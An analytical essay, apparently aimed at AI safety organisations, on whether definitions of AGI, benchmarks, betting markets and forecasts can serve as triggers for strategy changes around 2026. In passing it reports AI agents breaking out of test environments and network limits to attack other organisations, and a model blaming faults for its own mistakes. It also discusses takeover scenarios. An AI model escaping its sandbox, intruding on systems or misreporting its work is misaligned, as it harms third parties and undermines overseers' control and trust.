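The automated-coder milestones come early enough only if the slow account is right. If an organisation gives the fast account a 40% chance and waits for an automated coder before changing its plans, then by its own estimate there is a 40% chance that danger will arrive before it has finished changing them. It would have enough time in the other 60% of cases, but those are the cases in which speed matters least.

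Definitions based on automated coding are much more closely linked to risk than those based on exam scores or company profits, because automated coding is a step in a specific process by which AI could become dangerous. Suppose the organisation puts the chance of danger within three years at 20%, and expects an automated coder to exist by its next review in 60% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the others. Its estimate of the chance of danger would then rise to 60% if the coder exists at the review and fall to 10% if it does not. These figures are invented, and somebody who accepts the computing-power objection would expect a coder in many more of the harmless cases. The late arrival of a coder would also be little evidence about the risk of attacks by existing AI systems.

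An organisation that takes the fast account seriously should therefore have its new plan under way before anyone announces an automated coder. It can start the review when outside evaluators find that AI is substantially speeding up research at a leading company. METR's November estimate, though uncertain, is enough reason to start the review.

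## What the definitions said when AGI was declared in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. If the published definitions work as triggers, people should have been able to use them to tell within days whether the two men were right.

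### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's claim was more modest than the slogan. According to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. The answer had no commercial consequences, because OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped AGI from their contract in April. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

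OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company had definitions it could have used. Constantin cites one, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and OpenAI's charter has a stricter one, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, comes close to the charter's wording because it covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches points out that neither the announcement nor the technical report on Astra's safety included a GDPval score. A high score would have been relevant but would not have settled the matter, since GDPval uses one-off tasks and a job lasts for months.

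The results OpenAI did publish are hard to relate to the charter without scores for human workers on the same tasks. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Although Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench, it might still outperform people at most work, because people might score even lower on the same test.

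Huang explained even less about what he meant by AGI. He cited four years of rapid progress at OpenAI, and the figures in his post were about hardware that Nvidia sells. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang first wrote that Astra was trained on 300,000 Grace Blackwell chips, then deleted the post and changed the number to 100,000. This was his second declaration of the year. In the first, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). If AGI had already arrived by then, Astra cannot have brought it, so Huang must have either changed his definition or decided that his first declaration was wrong.

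The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post. That call was more useful to a safety organisation than Huang's statement, and it did not depend on whether Astra was AGI. According to Information Age, Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, although he also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

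### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents researchers who study general intelligence, tried to supply a standard for judging the claims. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, but says that the field has no generally accepted test.

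Astra had direct results on several recent benchmarks. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. OpenAI reported most of these figures. The society's strongest independent evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.

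For some of the older tests, such as the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. GPT-4.5 had passed a short version of the imitation game in 2025. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Astra could probably do as well in conversation as its predecessors, but a developer can train a newer model to sound less human, so this assumption needs checking.

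Astra had not been tested on other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. Nobody is known to have given it Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, or Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The employment test is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so GDPval results for Astra would have partly filled the same gap.

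The AGI Society raises a further problem about which system a claim refers to. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra can do original mathematics of that kind, and it shouldn't count towards whether Astra is AGI. A safety organisation should still take it into account, because the danger depends on what any of OpenAI's models can do.

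### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

One test in the society's comparison has a fixed pass mark, which most definitions of AGI lack. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew up ten very different tasks for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

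Marcus disputed Huang's claim and cited these criteria. This was a better way to disagree than most because he and Brundage had written the list almost two years earlier. Brundage expected more from AI than Marcus did, so neither could easily have designed the list to suit his own side.

A pass mark of eight out of ten also stops one odd task from delaying the result for years, as the model Ferrari task may do for Metaculus's harder question. A system with an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each task would succeed at all ten only about 11% of the time, but at eight or more about 68% of the time.

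The individual tasks are less clear than the count. Several require work of "Pulitzer" or "Oscar" calibre, which the judges of those prizes dispute every year. Another requires a system to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof was a task of this kind, but one difficult proof does not show that it could handle every proof in the literature. Nobody is known to have scored Astra on all ten tasks.

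### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark with an exact score can still support two different conclusions about the same system. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in a turn-based game it has never seen, without instructions, and it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

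With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model chooses which notes to carry forward, and the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own software to preserve that reasoning and to compress long conversations so that they still fit in the model's memory. A person in the first situation would have to write down everything important after each turn and then forget the rest. The scores also varied with how much reasoning the testers allowed:

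| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing only the reasoning setting moved Astra's score by 45 percentage points with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with OpenAI's software. With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

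There is a reasonable case for each harness. The people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier moves, and customers will use Astra with OpenAI's software, so the higher score is closer to what the model can do in practice. But the Provider Adapter differs between companies, which makes their models hard to compare. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. By that standard, Astra did not meet a necessary condition for AGI, although it got nearly full marks with the Provider Adapter on the same day. A safety organisation should usually pay more attention to the higher score, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will choose the software that works best.

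ARC Prize's definition of AGI includes the phrase "as efficiently as a human", which can also be read in two ways, as efficiency in actions or in money. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it was far less efficient in money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay people for nearly 1,500 attempts at a game, not counting bonuses.

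ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI on the basis of either score, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world is messier. The organisation had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It plans to build harder benchmarks as models improve, for as long as it can find tasks that separate them from people. The series can therefore show that a system is not yet AGI, but no single score in it would show that a system is AGI.

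### How well the definitions are made

Researchers still meant different things by AGI when Astra came out. Musser interviewed three of them after the launch for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and they disagreed in ways that another benchmark score would not resolve. Blaise Agüera y Arcas still thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and thought it lacked a creative spark.

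The June 2026 paper *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore sets out to judge the definitions instead of the systems. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether it can be turned into a test whose result competent people would agree on
- whether it requires breadth across fields that it fixes in advance
- whether it states what part autonomy plays
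- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, for example the median adult or an expert in the field
- whether its threshold stays the same once results are known

A separate audit records who wrote the definition and who may change it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, and whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision. The paper gives no total score because it would make a well-made test with a self-interested judge look much like a vague test with an independent judge.

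The paper sorts definitions into families according to what they count as an achievement. It then tries them on a claim that many people were making in 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks:

| Family | What it counts | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people on a set of tasks | Yes |
| Economic | Replacing paid human work | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
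| Capability scale | Position on a scale of ability and breadth | No |
| Psychometric | A profile of human cognitive abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | How efficiently a system learns new skills | No |
| Deflationary | No single thing | Refuses to give a yes or no |

Performance definitions, the only family that supports the claim, are rated low on breadth, autonomy and comparison because the person making the claim can choose both the tasks and the people to beat. OpenAI's charter, the main example of an economic definition, is rated partial on all five criteria. This fits what happened in September, when people could see roughly what evidence the charter called for but not how much would be enough. Brockman's remark would rate lower than any of these definitions because it named no test or comparison group and came from the president of the company that built the model.

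These ratings are the judgement of one researcher, who chose the definitions, devised the criteria and scored the results. He says other people still need to apply the method independently. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. The skill-acquisition verdict is the most likely to have changed since then, because the best competition entry on an earlier ARC benchmark had reached only 24%.

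The criteria are also based on the assumption that a definition is meant to settle public disputes. The author concedes that some false alarms, though a fault in a public standard, could be reasonable in a definition meant to prompt early protective action. A safety organisation could therefore still use a definition that scores poorly on these criteria as a trigger for a review.

### Betting on an announcement

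Some betting markets avoid the meaning of AGI by asking only whether OpenAI will announce it. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a market that pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the end of 2029, with OpenAI itself as the source. In April 2026 traders put the chance at 44%. On the betting site Polymarket, an announcement before 2027 stood at 12% in June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*

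Brockman's words show that it can be hard to agree on whether a company has announced something. Polymarket's 2025 question, as Struct reproduces it, would pay out if OpenAI "or an official representative" announced that the company had created AGI. The main source was official information, but a consensus of credible reporting also counted. Brockman is certainly an official representative, and headlines reported him as saying that AGI had arrived. But he was giving a personal view, and the company's own materials made no such claim.

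Traders seem to have taken the strict view of Altman's similar remark in late 2025, since "Yes" traded at a tenth of a cent late in that year's market. Betting on the 2026 version also seems to have continued after Brockman's briefing, since Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still treated what OpenAI would announce before 2027 as an open question on 7 September. There is no known ruling that Brockman's remarks counted, and no known formal declaration by OpenAI since. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI has not resolved, although Astra had been filmed playing Montezuma's Revenge.

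If traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes cases unrelated to AI where this went wrong. One market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. It did, but its filing came out on 1 June, and the market twice resolved to "No" and was disputed again. Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. In an earlier case, token holders decided that an outfit worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was not a suit, although several news outlets had called it one.

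The bitcoin case is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a market as a trigger. A company could build AGI in December and announce it in January, and a market with a December deadline would correctly resolve to "No". OpenAI also controls the outcome of these markets, because they can resolve to "Yes" only if it announces AGI. A company that feared regulation could stay silent indefinitely.

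### What would have produced one verdict

Suppose an organisation had written this trigger in the spring of 2026: "ARC Prize publishes a score of at least 90% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3, with the Standard harness, at any reasoning setting." On 3 September, everyone would have agreed that Astra had not met it. They would also have agreed that Astra had met the same trigger with the Provider Adapter in place of the Standard harness. If the trigger had said only "90% on ARC-AGI-3", the organisation's staff could have argued for months about whether Astra had met it.

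The wording works because it leaves little to decide afterwards. It specifies the test, the pass mark and the conditions, and it makes an outside body responsible for the result. That body can publish a score whether or not the developer claims anything, which the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could not do. The list that Marcus and Brundage wrote together, despite disagreeing, also has a pass mark, but it leaves the quality of a novel or screenplay to judges. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify the tasks, the comparison group or the judge. More than two months after the briefing, nobody had used it to settle whether Astra is AGI.

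In the earlier example, a trigger this precise would have saved the organisation nearly all of the six months it spent arguing.

This precision creates a mismatch that insurers call basis risk, because the trigger now refers to a set of games rather than to the danger itself. An organisation can use the same wording for an ability it actually fears, such as hacking. OpenAI had already placed Astra above the Critical threshold for hacking in its own safety framework.

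## Whether general AGI milestones come too late

The main worry about general milestones is that even one as precise as a test score can be reached too late for a change in strategy to be useful. General milestones are definitions that describe broad ability (Metaculus's two questions, OpenAI's charter, Google DeepMind's levels) instead of one skill such as programming or hacking.

### The point of no return

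Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that people in AI safety should plan their careers around the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He objects that they plan around the date of AI takeover instead, which they imagine as AI systems running governments and monopolising violence. He thinks the point of no return could come years before "classic milestones" such as the deployment of superhuman AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about catastrophes in general, including climate change, where the effects come long after the last chance to prevent them.

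Kokotajlo gives three examples. In one, a company confines a superhuman agent to its own computers, nobody knows how to make such an agent safe, and rivals will soon build and release their own. AI might take years to conquer the world after that, but there is no time left to convince the rivals. In another, AI systems are still weak and narrow, but they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, and has made politics so tribal that nobody takes warnings about AI seriously.

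In the first case, the company's agent might meet a published definition, although perhaps only the company would know. The other two cases involve no AGI, so both Metaculus questions would still be open when the chance was lost, and no system would have reached Google DeepMind's competent level.

Political events in 2026 partly contradict the second example. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres merged with fears about AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face, and produced far more support for regulation than years of warnings had. Safety organisations probably had more influence in September than in June, even though AI had become more capable and more profitable. An organisation therefore should not assume that every month of waiting reduces its influence.

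The point of no return also depends on who is acting. A government could shut down a data centre long after a charity that funds doctoral students could no longer affect the outcome, so each organisation has to estimate its own date. There may also be no single date. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that this may have begun already. If an organisation's influence halves every year, action never becomes useless, but waiting two years for a milestone leaves the organisation with only a quarter of its original influence.

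### Adding the delays

An organisation has to finish changing its strategy before the point of no return, which may come earlier than superintelligence. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. The organisation in the earlier examples needs 24 months, including six for argument, so if it starts when weakly general AI arrives, it would finish four months before superintelligence. If the point of no return comes a year before superintelligence, the organisation would finish eight months too late.

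The argument may take longer than six months. METR dated the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025 but published this finding on 5 November 2026, about 13 months later, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR, according to thezvi, who also notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because distinguishing a new trend from noise takes months of results. An organisation that began its 18-month response on the day of METR's report would be ready in May 2028.

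That may already be too late, because the *AI 2027* team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues warned in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. According to thezvi, Eli Lifland, a member of the team, worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Even the latest date in that range, November 2027, is six months before the organisation would be ready.

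Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a similar warning that month. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises his view as a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano thinks existing methods of assessing risk are probably not good enough to detect problems in time. He also expects that a company that built such a system and withheld it would struggle to prevent its theft, which is close to Kokotajlo's first example.

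These forecasts come from people who have worried about AI for years, and thezvi, who shares the worry, thinks some of them have changed their views too much because of one report. But the argument doesn't depend on their exact dates. It requires only a substantial chance that AI research speeds itself up within two years, since a general milestone would then leave too little time to change safety strategy.

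### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for safety, whatever definition it used. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, which clearly worked once it exploded and had an immediate effect on the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of success nor an immediate effect.

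Their first reason is diffusion, the slow process by which people put a technology to use. Companies have to design products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and this took decades for electricity and computers. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. A system that could do most jobs would therefore take them over only gradually.

Their second reason is that they think people can withhold power from an AI system at any level of capability, so no threshold exists beyond which humanity must lose control. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on the environment people let it operate in. For example, being able to write a difficult program is a capability, and permission to order materials or direct experiments is power. They expect commercial incentives to discourage companies from deploying AI without oversight,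 and want regulation to strengthen those incentives where necessary.

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that people will only be able to recognise AGI in retrospect. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, so no laboratory test can establish that it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. Tests of behaviour can be run in a laboratory, but developers can train a system to pass them without making it useful elsewhere.

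The diffusion argument is convincing for harms that require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment, but much weaker for harms that can start inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment, before any customer had adopted them, and a company that automates its own research does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. The attack also complicates the distinction between capability and power, because the agents gained access to another company's systems without anybody deciding to give it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had designed the environment badly and could design a better one. This reply is fair if the environments improve at least as fast as the agents' skill at escaping them.

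They expect the cost of computing and the slow collection of real-world data to limit how fast AI can improve itself, but they accept that they could be wrong, and so call early warning systems for recursive self-improvement important. They say definitions of AGI do not provide this warning, because AGI could arrive long before recursive self-improvement or long after it. Kokotajlo agrees on this point, although he expects much faster change. Both sides would tell a safety organisation not to wait for an announcement of AGI.

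The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits this advice. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs of critical hacking ability in Astra. Anthropic suspended external hacking tests and its riskier training that month, after its models broke into three organisations during evaluations. OpenAI paused again in September, when an agent in training got past its network restrictions, and it later withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to thezvi in *AI #188*. No company is known to have paused because Brockman or Huang declared AGI.

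### The case for waiting

Someone who expects a slow takeoff can accept that there is a point of no return and still think a general milestone comes early enough. The October 2026 Metaculus forecast gives a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives more than 117 months, almost ten years, after weakly general AI. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a related delay, from the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. If danger grows with the number of jobs people hand over to AI, the organisation has years to respond after the first such AI arrives.

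Waiting also improves the response. Research on 2026 systems may be useless for 2032 systems, and a safety group that waits for the milestone can study the systems it has to make safe. Governments and donors would probably take AI safety more seriously after a widely known milestone, which could speed up the response.

An early alarm, on the other hand, does definite harm. Suppose a foundation's scholarship programme admits ten doctoral students a year, who graduate after four years. If it stops admitting students in 2025 and the danger comes at the end of 2033, the field has 50 fewer trained researchers by then, because the intakes of 2025 to 2029 would all have graduated.

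An organisation that announces its alarm can also lose credibility. *AI 2027* put the decisive events in 2027, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved to 2028 while the team was writing it. When the team published later dates, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed a Guardian report on them under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Kokotajlo pointed out that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 from the start, but many readers probably remembered only the year in the title.

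thezvi, in *AI #194*, expects the same to happen on a larger scale if 2027 passes quietly. He thinks the people who gave warnings should then lose some credibility, but only about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, after he had given Donald Trump a real chance and others had put Clinton at 99%. He fears that critics will instead use a quiet 2027 to dismiss every concern about AI. This is a serious cost for a group whose influence depends on politicians believing its next warning.

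Most of the harm from acting early comes from public predictions and from changes that are hard to reverse, which weakens the case for waiting. A foundation can draft a new plan, talk to possible grantees and admit five students instead of ten without predicting anything. The case for waiting also depends on takeoff being slow, which an organisation can't verify before the milestone arrives. If takeoff is fast, the organisation can't recover the time it spent waiting.

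### Acting on the forecast date

One remedy is to act when forecasters expect the milestone soon, instead of when it arrives. The two-year condition in OpenAI's charter works this way, and Metaculus publishes suitable forecasts free of charge. An organisation might decide to change its plans whenever the median date is less than two years away. The medians have moved as follows:

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | Time away | First general AI |
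|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | July 2032 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

An organisation that adopted the rule on 18 July 2025 would have had to act at once, since the median for Anthony's question on weakly general AI was 2 May 2027. By 20 June 2026 the rule no longer applied, because the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028, three days beyond the two-year limit. By 26 October the rule applied again, with the median more than a year inside that limit. For the question on the first general AI system, the rule would not have applied on any of these dates.

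Following the rule exactly would have delayed the organisation by 15 months. Its new plan takes 18 months to carry out, so if it had started in July 2025 and kept going, it would have been ready in January 2027. If it had returned to its old plan in June 2026 and restarted the new one from scratch in October, it would have been ready in April 2028. It would also have spent the months between June and October undoing work that it needed.

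Using a more cautious figure than the median does not solve the problem. Suppose the rule had been to act when the first general AI system had at least a 25% chance of arriving within two years. In February 2025 Metaculus put the 25% date at October 2026, so the rule would have applied. By October 2025 the date had moved to October 2028, three years away, and the rule would no longer have applied. In October 2026 the date was March 2028, 17 months away, and the rule would have applied again.

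A better rule uses different thresholds for starting and stopping. The organisation might switch to its new plan when the median is less than two years away, and return to its old plan only if the median rises above three years and stays there for six months. Given the medians above, it would have started in July 2025 and never stopped. However, a false alarm lasts longer under this rule, so it is better suited to preparations that are useful on any timetable than to cancelling a scholarship programme.

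Choosing a different threshold cannot correct a wrong forecast. On 21 December 2024, the median date for weakly general AI on Metaculus was 11 December 2026. Six weeks before that date, the question was still open and the median was almost nine months later. Forecasts of what AI can do, however, have tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These findings are compatible with the Metaculus delay because that question requires a specific demonstration as well as ability.

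Even specialists can miss a sudden change. In August 2026, under the most aggressive of the *AI 2027* team's models, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues then inferred from METR's report that this had happened. A rule based on the August forecast would have triggered only after the acceleration it was meant to anticipate.

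Forecasts do not remove the delay in recognising a milestone either. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September 2026, a month earlier. Metaculus dates the milestone to the day the system became public, so forecasters saw at least a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed but nobody had established that it qualified.

### Why the forecast dates differ by twenty years

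Organisations that act on forecasts also have to choose whose to use. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three that appeared in 2026 and finds that they use different definitions. The table adds the latest forecasts from Metaculus and the *AI 2027* team:

| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April to May | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | 2050 |
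| *AI 2027* team | April | Automated coder | 2028 to 2030 |
| *State of AI Report* | October | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Metaculus | October | First general AI system | November 2030 |
| *AI 2027* team | November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| *AI 2027* team | November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is unusually honest in grading its own predictions. It marked two of its ten predictions from the previous year as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and it counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them hold. But Lee objects that the report does not define AGI, so nobody can grade its prediction for 2027 in the same way.

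The largest gap is between the institute's experts and the *AI 2027* team, whose dates in April were 20 to 22 years apart. Some of this comes from the definitions, since an AI can meet the programming milestone without being able to do the work of lawyers and accountants. On Metaculus, where much the same community forecasts an easier and a harder milestone, the two medians were three to six years apart on every date in the first table. If the definition matters roughly as much here, it explains about three to six years of the gap, and the rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

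The team's forecasts support this conclusion. Their last milestone requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as hard as the institute's definition, apart from the limit on cost. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so in their view meeting the harder definition takes perhaps a year or two longer. The comparison is imperfect because the institute questioned its panel six months earlier, before METR's report on Anthropic. The panel is also not known to have forecast when the automated coder will arrive. Some members may expect it by 2030, followed by a long wait while AI learns everything else. They would then disagree with the team about the speed of takeoff rather than about when AI will automate programming.

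The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave that an 80% chance, so its answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Judging by Todd's evidence, the panel's date is probably too late, but he tested forecasts over 18 months. Experts who underestimate next year's models could still be right that some kinds of work will remain hard to automate for decades.

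The average of 2028 and 2050 is 2039, a date neither group has argued for, and a plan designed for 2039 could fail if either group is right. thezvi proposes a better standard, that a plan should not assume there will be time after 2027 but should still work if 2027 passes without a crisis. The foundation could meet this standard by paying for better monitoring of AI companies now and keeping a smaller scholarship programme running.

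## Uneven abilities and definitions that cover all tasks

AI improves faster at some tasks than at others, a pattern often called jaggedness. This is one reason forecasts based on different definitions of AGI can differ by years. A system meets a definition that covers all tasks only when its weakest abilities meet the standard, and by then its strongest abilities may have been dangerous for years.

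### The jagged frontier

The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They gave management consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants worked faster and produced better answers. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were right less often than those who didn't. The frontier is called jagged because the model can do some tasks but not others that seem about equally hard to a person.

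Helen Toner's conference talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives several examples of AI's uneven abilities from 2024 and 2025. The best models of 2024 answered about half the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to identify whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Google's Gemini sold merchandise through an online shop, but blamed technical faults for problems caused mostly by its own misplaced clicks. Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

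GPT-6 Astra is uneven in a different way. It scored almost perfectly on research-level mathematics but much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people can solve, until software preserved its reasoning between turns. Most of that gap therefore came from losing its reasoning between turns. The AGI Society also lists a score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. That score could reflect a weakness in the model or a hard test.

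### One system and several verdicts

Suppose testers compare an AI system with skilled adults on ten kinds of task and get these invented results:

| Kind of task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Finding security flaws | 99 |
| Mathematics | 99 |
| Programming | 97 |
| Reviewing research | 95 |
| Translation | 90 |
| Drafting contracts | 85 |
| Financial analysis | 70 |
| Teaching | 55 |
| Planning events | 30 |
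| Running a project for months | 10 |

The average is 73. The system passes the 50th percentile on eight of the ten tasks, so it does most tasks at the level Google DeepMind calls competent. It reaches the 90th percentile on only five, so it falls just short of expert, which requires that level on most tasks. If the definition requires the 50th percentile on all ten tasks, the system fails because of event planning and long projects.

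Swapping the first and last scores gives a system that is superb at running projects and poor at finding security flaws. The average, the lowest score and the number of tasks above each percentile stay the same. A criminal would have far less use for this system, but none of the verdicts change, because the rules treat all tasks alike.

The delay can be long. If the original system's lowest score rises by ten percentile points a year, the system will take four years to pass the 50th percentile on every task, and it will have been at the 99th percentile in finding security flaws the whole time.

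A 99th-percentile score does not by itself show that a system is dangerous, since one security specialist in a hundred is already that good. But a company can run thousands of copies of an AI specialist at once and rent them to customers who could never recruit a human that skilled. Percentiles also stop being informative at the top, where a system slightly better than the best specialist would get the same score as one that works a thousand times as fast.

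### Ten abilities and a total out of 100

The researchers behind *A Definition of AGI* define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. The published scores are these:

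| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores 36 of the 40 points for the first four abilities but only 21 of the 60 for the others. In August 2026, the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed scores for only these two models, so Astra has no official total.

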